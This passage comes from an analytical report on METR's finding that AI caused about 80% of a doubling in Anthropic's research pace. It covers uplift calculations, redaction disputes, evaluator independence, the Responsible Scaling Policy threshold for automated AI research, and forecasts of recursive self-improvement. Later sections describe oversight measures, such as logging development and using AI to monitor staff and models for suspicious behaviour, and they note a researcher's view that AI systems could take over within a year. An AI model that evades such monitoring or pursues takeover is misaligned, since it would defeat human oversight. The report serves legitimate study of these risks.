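The size of this correction depends heavily on how long the speedup has lasted. Suppose a company's total research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute, used to double every year, and this was just enough to keep its methods improving at a steady pace. If its methods now improve three times as fast, its effort has to double three times a year. Ordinary growth still supplies one of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other two. If labour's exponent is one half, each doubling of effort takes a fourfold rise in labour, so the uplift has to grow 16-fold in a year, or double every three months.

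If this company needed an uplift of 9 at the start, it would need 18 after three months and 144 after a year. Nobody reports an uplift near 144 at Anthropic. Perhaps AI has driven the faster pace for only a few months, which would fit METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Or ideas may not be getting harder to find this quickly, and Davidson thinks progress recently became easier. Cotra's step from 9 to 10 is a small correction by comparison, and it is the least certain part of the calculation.

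### What METR's 80% implies

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, whereas METR attributes 80% of it to AI. Suppose the pace exactly doubled, and that hiring and the other non-AI factors also work by improving methods. On METR's estimate, those factors alone would raise the pace to 1.2 times the baseline. If training compute supplied half of baseline growth, methods would then be improving 1.4 times as fast as before. The full doubling requires them to improve three times as fast, so AI has to multiply their progress by 3/1.4, or about 2.14. Squaring this gives a labour uplift of about 4.6, roughly half of what the same assumptions require if AI caused the whole doubling.

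This calculation adds AI's contribution last. If AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8, methods would have to improve 2.6 times as fast, and the uplift would be about 6.8.

The exponent makes a bigger difference. Ryan Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, but he writes in the Redwood Research essay that 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour uplift required for a doubling. Where AI has an 80% share, the calculation adds AI last.

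| Labour's exponent | AI causes 80%, f = 1/3 | AI causes 80%, f = 1/2 | AI causes all, f = 1/3 | AI causes all, f = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 13 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The required uplift ranges from 2.5 to 39, even though every cell assumes an acceleration of 2. METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, adds more uncertainty. With an exponent of one half, f = 1/2 and an 80% share, the required uplift is about 2 for an acceleration of 1.3 and about 7.7 for an acceleration of 3.

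Companies' spending gives some evidence about labour's exponent. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company gets the most progress for its money by spending on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests that labour's exponent is below 0.55. If a company spent 30% of its research budget on staff, labour's exponent would be 0.3, and the required uplift would be 13 instead of 4.6. But the rule assumes that companies can freely buy more of either input, which is doubtful when chips or good researchers are scarce.

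### If experiment compute also grew faster

All of these figures assume that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than before. If the company expanded it in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli argues, AI would have to make researchers only 2.14 times as fast, rather than 4.6 times, to multiply progress in methods by 2.14. METR's 80% would then include the effect of the extra compute.

The Cobb-Douglas function may also be the wrong choice, because it implies that fast enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general function, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), adds a number, the elasticity, for how easily one input can replace the other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the speed of research if their compute stayed the same. AI then couldn't multiply progress in methods by 2.14 just by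 making researchers faster, so METR's 80% could be right only if experiment compute had also grown faster.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share, that is some evidence for this view, but only if experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

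Kwa estimates the uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor, without using METR's doubling. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up their other work. With a Cobb-Douglas function for code and other work, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate depends on researchers' choices as well as their speed. If every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would limit progress. An eightfold rise means researchers found uses for the extra code. Kwa assumes they divide their time sensibly, which implies the code was worth the time it took.

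Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work, and the uplift hardly changes. If code replaces other work poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers must write 23 times as much code per hour and spend only 17% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.75. If code replaces other work very well (an elasticity of 3), they must write only 4.2 times as much per hour but spend 95% of their time on it, and the uplift is 3.07. The uplift is this stable partly by luck, because small changes in elasticity have almost no effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and the reported increase is close to that.

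AI probably helps most with the least important code. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

Longer code could lower the uplift estimate further. In METR's early 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without access to AI added more lines when they had access, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many. If code at Anthropic is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, which is Kwa's rough central value, output has risen about 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. If half of the code left after that adjustment is also worthless, the basic formula gives an uplift of about 1.5. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, but some colleagues at METR give these problems more weight.

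Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, months before the acceleration to which METR's 80% estimate applies. Code output was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's formula, an uplift of 4.6 would require 21 times the old output, or about 16 times if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast. On the trend of early 2026, Anthropic could plausibly have come close to that by October. An uplift of 12 would require 144 times the old output, unless AI had also greatly sped up the rest of researchers' work, such as reading and planning.

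Kwa also guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of R&D at Anthropic. That looks much easier to reach than Cotra's figure, but it counts only progress in methods, not the progress that comes from training compute. Greenblatt's version of the same formula includes both and gives 5.3.

### Why Redwood Research doubted a fourfold uplift

Greenblatt wrote the Redwood Research essay in response to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gave the fourfold figure from the March staff survey. An uplift of 4, taken literally, would make methods improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of progress to methods, so Anthropic's models would improve about 1.75 times as fast. That would have been close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic, and Greenblatt thought it very unlikely, though the essay offers little direct evidence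 for this. Greenblatt's best guess for the uplift was 1.55, and Greenblatt had the impression that well-informed Anthropic employees also thought it was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic had avoided the dramatic conclusion differently, by estimating that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thought 5.3 would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic did not publish its method, but 40 is about what the table gives for an exponent of 0.3 when training compute supplies half of baseline growth. On those assumptions, even a true uplift of 12 in October would have made Anthropic's models improve only about 1.55 times as fast.

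METR's result is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's guess unless the uplift rose quickly after April. With Greenblatt's own numbers, AI can cause 80% of a doubling only if the uplift is between 3.3 and 4.2, depending on the order in which one adds the causes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks such growth for coding by subtracting 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimating how long the remainder takes to double. Growth from 1.55 in April to 3.3 in October would mean that the remainder doubled about every three months, and growth to 12 would mean that it doubled about every six weeks.

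Greenblatt seems not to have expected such growth. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's April guess fits that prediction, since an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 1.18 times as fast. Greenblatt later helped Cotra with the modelling behind the tenfold estimate, so the two calculations are not independent, though Greenblatt does not necessarily accept the tenfold figure now.

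### Does the staff's figure of 12 support METR's attribution?

Cotra writes that the tenfold estimate "lines up surprisingly well" with what staff reported. One way to test this is to calculate how fast models would improve at different uplifts. METR's estimate implies that AI's contribution alone would make Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast as before. The table shows the pace each uplift would produce if training and experiment compute kept growing as before and ideas were no harder to find.

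| Labour uplift | Where it comes from | Pace with equal exponents, f = 1/2 | Pace with Greenblatt's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate, second quarter | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Staff survey, March | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| 12 | Staff polls, October | 2.23 | 2.95 |

With Greenblatt's numbers, an uplift of 12 would nearly triple the pace, but METR found only a doubling. The staff's figure matches METR's result only after a correction for ideas becoming harder to find, and nobody knows how large that correction should be.

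A rough correction for overconfidence and low-value work cuts the staff's answer from 12 to about 4 or 5. This lower figure fits METR's 80% equally well, since that estimate requires 4.6 with no correction for harder ideas. The agreement is weak evidence because we can cut the staff's answer by more than half and still find assumptions that fit.

Cotra also assumes that AI caused the speedup and works out from that how much faster the researchers must be, so the calculation can't show that AI was the cause. The same doubling could have come largely from hiring or experiment compute, and staff might still have answered 12.

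Still, if staff had reported an uplift of 1.5, AI could hardly have caused 80% of a doubling under any row of the first table. Their actual answers were high enough to remove that objection to METR's estimate. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is at the very bottom of the required range, but the uplift was probably still rising, so it also weakens the objection.

A measured uplift would be much better evidence than either. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note published on 30 November, describes a pilot of one method. Participants each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

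This design avoids the main problems of METR's earlier trials, because nobody has to work without AI and participants can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. But the 1.8 measures only Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.6, not how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6's uplift was 1.5, Fable 5's would be 2.7, assuming that the rest of research sped up as much as this task did. That assumption is generous, because a script's speed is easy to measure and the participants did not have to decide which problem to work on. With harder tasks and a series of such comparisons going back to the models of 2024, METR could estimate the whole uplift without relying on people's own estimates of their speed.

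## How far can outsiders check the 80% figure?

Outsiders can check METR's doubling against published benchmark scores, but they have nothing similar for the 80% figure. METR reached that figure by weighing records and interviews from inside Anthropic, and according to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for it. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement and how much the missing evidence could change the answer.

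### The terms of publication

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text without METR's agreement, so outsiders might not see all the evidence for a finding. METR could tell readers that this had happened and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, as Brinsa reports.

Under these terms, if Anthropic had cut only the evidence against AI being the main cause, METR's 80% would still reflect that evidence, because METR had seen it. But readers cannot tell whether METR weighed the evidence well.

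METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It used a table to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important redactions where they occur in the text.

METR had worked under different terms two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the November team saw data on training and on unreleased models. That material was much more sensitive, so heavier redaction was to be expected.

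### Which gaps affect the 80%

Bot Mutiny lists the items METR's table marks as seen but not publishable: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The forecasts matter least here because they bear on whether Anthropic will keep speeding up, and are little help in working out what was driving its progress in October.

The estimates of algorithmic progress would mostly help outsiders check the size of the speedup. Outsiders have to use benchmark scores to infer how much faster Anthropic's methods are improving, which means guessing how much of its earlier progress came from training compute. A direct estimate would remove that guess, but it wouldn't show whether AI, new staff or extra experiments had improved the methods. Monthly estimates would be more useful, because readers could compare them with the dates when employees got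 each new internal model. If methods repeatedly began to improve faster a few months after a new model arrived, AI would be a more likely cause than hiring.

The phrase "key intermediate measures" is vague, perhaps necessarily. METR received data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the phrase may well refer to results from the separate stages of training. Those results could show whether the speedup came from reinforcement learning alone.

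The details of bottlenecks, the inputs that currently hold research back, probably matter most. METR did publish its view that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next year, but, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's researchers have enough compute because they use it well or because the company gave them far more of it.

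If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown to four times what the old trend implied, someone who counts that growth as a separate cause could attribute nearly half of the acceleration to it alone.

The check that Anthropic cancelled concerned a related question, how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. If a company raised capability research from 60% to 90% of its experiment compute, its capability researchers would have 1.5 times as much compute, even with the same total. Under Greenblatt's formula, its models would then improve about 10% faster if better methods normally account for half of its progress. That would explain about a ninth of a 1.9-fold acceleration. So the check could have tested only a minor alternative to AI as an explanation for the speedup, and only if it had also covered the baseline period.

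Losing the check matters mainly because it shows that Anthropic set the limits of the investigation. Anthropic could drop a line of inquiry partway through or decline individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that publishing the details would harm Anthropic commercially and could help its rivals speed up. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same two reasons in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that others would find it hard to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

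The first reason is commercial. The second is partly a safety argument, because Anthropic has called on the whole industry to slow down and would undermine that call by teaching its competitors to speed up. Both are reasons for secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to any particular cut.

Both reasons apply more strongly to some details than to others. A description of a new training method could help a competitor. A ratio, such as how much faster experiment compute grew after October 2025 than before, would help much less, though competitors and investors would no doubt want it. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

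A week earlier, on 27 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had written to request the unredacted report by 4 December or else an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). White refused to supply the report or the omitted information, and gave one general explanation for all the redactions.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a copy shared in confidence by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee whose job is scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

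Confidential disclosure would address most of Anthropic's stated objection, provided that nothing leaked. The committee might still not know whether 80% is right. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of parliament would need technical advisers to choose between them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, would be an obvious source of advisers.

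In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would legally require Anthropic to hand over evidence, whereas Byrne has so far only asked. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having a public report at all. He wants Congress to get the unredacted text and also everything that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know and really think about the subject. That would allow a better test of the 80% figure, because even METR's full text presents the evidence as METR selected and arranged it.

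### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics doubted METR before it published anything about the speedup. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. Amodei had compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

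Much of Gyges's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The November assessment also had a more specific conflict of interest, because one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review that person's work. The review was a reasonable precaution, but it cannot undo any influence the person had on how the team framed its questions.

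METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under criteria Anthropic published in October, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment, which addresses the most obvious financial problem. But this kind of work requires a company's permission, and METR will presumably want to do it again.

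An evaluator who wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic would have had no clear reason to say 80% instead of 50%. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors might like to hear that its models were speeding up their own development. But the same finding attracts regulators' attention and brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

A shared outlook is harder to rule out as a source of bias than a wish to please. People who work and socialise with AI researchers, and who have expected AI to automate research for years, may interpret ambiguous evidence as those researchers do. However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was at least willing to change its mind. That is more reason to trust the doubling than the 80%, because after finding a speedup the team still had to decide how much of it was due to AI, the cause it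 had set out to investigate.

METR's record of criticising Anthropic is better evidence of independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected that the staff survey was weak and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR thought this had probably happened.

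METR also used its new access to correct the public record. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

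Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but someone who read only that sentence could have thought the true figure was 1.3. In its companion review, METR went further and said it was plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator worried mainly about being invited back would probably not have published this, though it is evidence of METR's candour about the size of the speedup, not of its skill at finding the cause.

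### Why full access did not settle the question

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and even honest evaluators can be wrong. METR's team did not fully agree even on the doubling, for which it had a measured trend. Anthropic's staff, who did not have to work around redactions, reached no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI. Publishing everything would therefore probably not produce an agreed figure, but it would let other researchers see how wide the range of reasonable answers is and where 80% falls within it.

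METR's staff also did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to. This matters more for the 80% than for the doubling, because Anthropic's scores can show how capable an internal model is but not how much it speeds up research. For that, METR had to rely on usage data and on what Anthropic's staff told it. A trial like METR's later pilot, but with Anthropic's best internal model, would have given METR its own measurement. It could have tested whether the 12-fold speedup that staff reported was roughly right, at least on one kind of task.

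### How METR thinks it could be wrong

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too low or too high. Bot Mutiny gives examples of both: automation may be closer than METR thinks, which would make the figure too low, and non-AI factors or an unusually slow historical rate may have made it too high. Increasingly saturated benchmarks add to the uncertainty.

If AI is closer to doing research alone than METR realised, it may already contribute work that METR credited to people. The speedup could then be larger, and AI's share of it could be above 80%. Non-AI factors would mean that METR gave AI too much credit for the speedup, but they would not make the measured speedup any smaller.

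An unusually slow baseline could push AI's share either way. Anthropic's AECI has recently gained about 29 points a year, compared with 15 in the baseline period. On METR's estimate, AI supplied about 11.2 of the 14 extra points, and other causes supplied 2.8. If 2025 was a poor year and Anthropic's normal pace was really 17.5 points, only 11.5 extra points need explaining. If METR had already counted the 2.5-point recovery from the poor year among the other causes, AI still supplied 11.2 points, and its share rises to 97%. If METR had mistaken the recovery for an effect of AI, AI supplied only 8.7 points, and its share falls to 76%. Readers would need METR's redacted reasoning to know which correction to make.

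### Checks that would not reveal secrets

Anthropic has continued to publish its own data, including the benchmark scores and pretraining results that Kaplan released on 4 December. Outsiders can use this data to check whether the faster pace has lasted, but they cannot determine its cause from scores alone.

A second evaluator could check the figure more thoroughly even if nothing more were published. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. If another team studied the same records and estimated AI's share before learning how METR had reached its answer, the gap between the two estimates would show how much the figure depends on who is judging. METR could run a smaller version of this test by having each member of its team write down a percentage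 before they confer, then publishing the spread, which would not help a competitor train a model.

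## What depends on whether AI is the cause?

If AI caused a company's pace to double, each better model can also help researchers build the next one. If the company doubled its pace by hiring or by catching up with its rivals, it gets its next model sooner, but that model doesn't speed up the one after it. This is why Anthropic made the cause part of the test in its safety policy, and why METR's estimate led several forecasters to expect fully automated AI research in 2027.

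### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

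Dramatic acceleration depends on both speed and cause. Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", relative to "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering". Extra staff, compute and general productivity don't count as automation. The link to automation must also be strong enough that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

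Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February, when the threshold was compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so the April version specified progress in overall capabilities. The July version excludes cases in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI, because Anthropic reasoned that whatever is holding progress back might go on cancelling AI's help. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

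### Does a 1.7-fold speedup from AI qualify?

METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. Whether the AI speedup meets the threshold depends mostly on what one compares it with.

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy instead uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models, which was probably higher. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic gained 15 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about 11.5 points a year over the longer period to Claude Opus 4.1. A pace 1.9 times the slower rate is about 1.5 times the faster one. The scores are too uncertain to rely much on this ratio, but replacing an average with the fastest period can only make the speedup look smaller.

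The policy also compares Anthropic's pace with the pace it would expect today without significant help from AI. That expected pace includes the effects of recent hiring and every other change unrelated to AI. By METR's estimate, those changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the baseline, so Anthropic is moving about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI's added help.

AI's share of the acceleration, s, strongly affects how fast the total pace must be to double what the other factors would produce alone. The total pace must reach 2s/(2s − 1) times the baseline.

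| AI's share of the acceleration | Total pace needed, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 6.0 |
| 50% or less | No pace is enough |

On a strict reading, METR's central figures therefore fall short in both comparisons. But METR would not have been surprised by a threefold speedup, which would pass the second comparison if AI's share is 80%. Anthropic also only needs to "expect" a doubling, so it could declare the threshold met before the full speedup appears in its scores.

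The condition about cause is much easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the speedup. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's records, guessed that AI caused 80% of it, and even half would arguably be substantial. Cotra considers only the comparison with the fastest sustained pace, and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

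### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which would make it an estimate of AI's contribution alone. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. If that estimate also covered only AI's contribution, it was higher for July than METR's figures imply for October.

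Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic calling the doubling threshold a "potential early warning". The danger it had in mind was AI speeding up its own development until effective compute grew by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. In the policy's own example, baseline progress multiplies effective compute by nine each year. At that rate, a factor of 10³ would take about three years, and a factor of 10¹⁰ more than ten.

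In its companion review, METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it found the models had plausibly crossed. These two findings are compatible because a model can cross the threshold without yet being able to cause the catastrophe.

Anthropic's public language became stronger over the next three months. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the later Haiku card put it at about 1.7. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes this in a post written the day after METR's report came out.

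The August estimate seems to describe how much AI was helping, while the 1.7 in the Haiku card is for the whole acceleration. The 1.5 is a minimum, so the true figure could be two. These numbers therefore can't be used to calculate how quickly AI's contribution grew from July to November, though Anthropic did become more willing to say that a doubling was near.

In the filing, Anthropic also describes faster AI research as something it wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. In this interpretation, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop, and that it will not slow down alone.

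### What would crossing the threshold oblige Anthropic to do?

Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

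Anthropic's plan for this threshold begins with ambitious security research projects, which it had already launched by April. The company also plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and test Claude's alignment systematically. Under the plan, its in-house testers should become better at getting around Claude's safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

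Anthropic intends to finish this work by the time its models reach the threshold. If it noticed late that they had, it would be running those models without the planned protections. In August, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was not close to completing the list and that even the full list would not be enough.

Crossing the threshold would also require outside review in some cases. Anthropic classes a model that crosses it as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model, and the public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to assess its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see the report with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer then comments publicly on the reasoning and on whether the redactions are justified. Reviewers must keep confidential details to themselves, so the secret evidence would not become public.

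This rule takes effect only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's finding that the July models had plausibly crossed it was therefore not enough to make the rule apply to the August report.

Anthropic firmly commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment would apply if even one careless rival were close behind, though Anthropic says it would still strongly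 consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic should be more willing to admit that a model has crossed its threshold because doing so has little downside. But Mowshowitz expects any leading AI company to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Anthropic could do this by disputing the cause of the speedup. It could accept METR's doubling in full and still deny a dramatic acceleration by crediting most of the doubling to staff and compute, and outsiders could not easily show that it was wrong.

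### Why gains from AI can compound

AI's help can grow with every model, because the company uses each model in the research that produces the next. A one-off gain can also raise a company's pace, but it does not grow as the models improve. If a company doubles its research staff, for example, the staff does not double again when the company builds a better model. Gains from catching up with a rival disappear once the company has caught up.

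Three hypothetical companies all move at 1.9 times their old pace today. A step is the amount of progress a company used to make in a year. The first company made a lasting one-off gain and stays at 1.9. The second made a temporary gain and returns to its old pace after one more step. At the third, AI adds 0.7 of the 1.9, and this contribution doubles each time the company completes a step. The table shows how many months each step takes.

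| Step, each worth a year of old progress | Lasting one-off gain | Temporary gain | Growing help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Second | 6.3 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Third | 6.3 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 12 | 1.8 |
| All four | 25 | 42 | 16 |

The three companies look identical for the first six months, which is why forecasters care so much about METR's judgement of the cause. The doubling in the last column is an invented rate, but not an extreme one. In one of its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI's contribution at Anthropic rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in the six months to November, a period in which the company made roughly as much progress as it used to make in a year.

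### The new forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which would outperform leading human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

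METR's figures surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their published forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development, progress reaches that pace about five months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

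They reached these dates by several methods, which depend on METR's 80% to very different degrees. One method extrapolates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, from the recent pace of progress, and gives July or September 2027. It does not assume that automation will speed up progress further, so it depends on the faster pace lasting but not on AI having caused it. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research work its models have automated gives late 2027. Extending what staff say about their own speedup gives mid-2028, but the group warns that staff may be too optimistic.

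The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model, which relies directly on METR's attribution. The forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later, because most of the runs they had kept showed the speedup growing faster than that between May and November.

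February 2027 deserves the least weight of these dates. The group had to discard nearly all of the model's runs to match METR's figures, so the forecast rests on unusual runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. Their surprise could also be a reason to doubt the 1.7. If someone initially put the chance of so large a speedup at 4%, and thought METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speedup was real than if it wasn't, they would raise that chance to only about 29%.

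Cotra starts from the estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and reasons that better models should by default speed them up more and more. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that nothing will weaken the feedback from better models to faster research.

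Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when anything happens.

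### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI may soon automate AI research completely. Davidson considers it moderate evidence that AI progress may then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second claim depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson wants to know whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate even if compute stays fixed.

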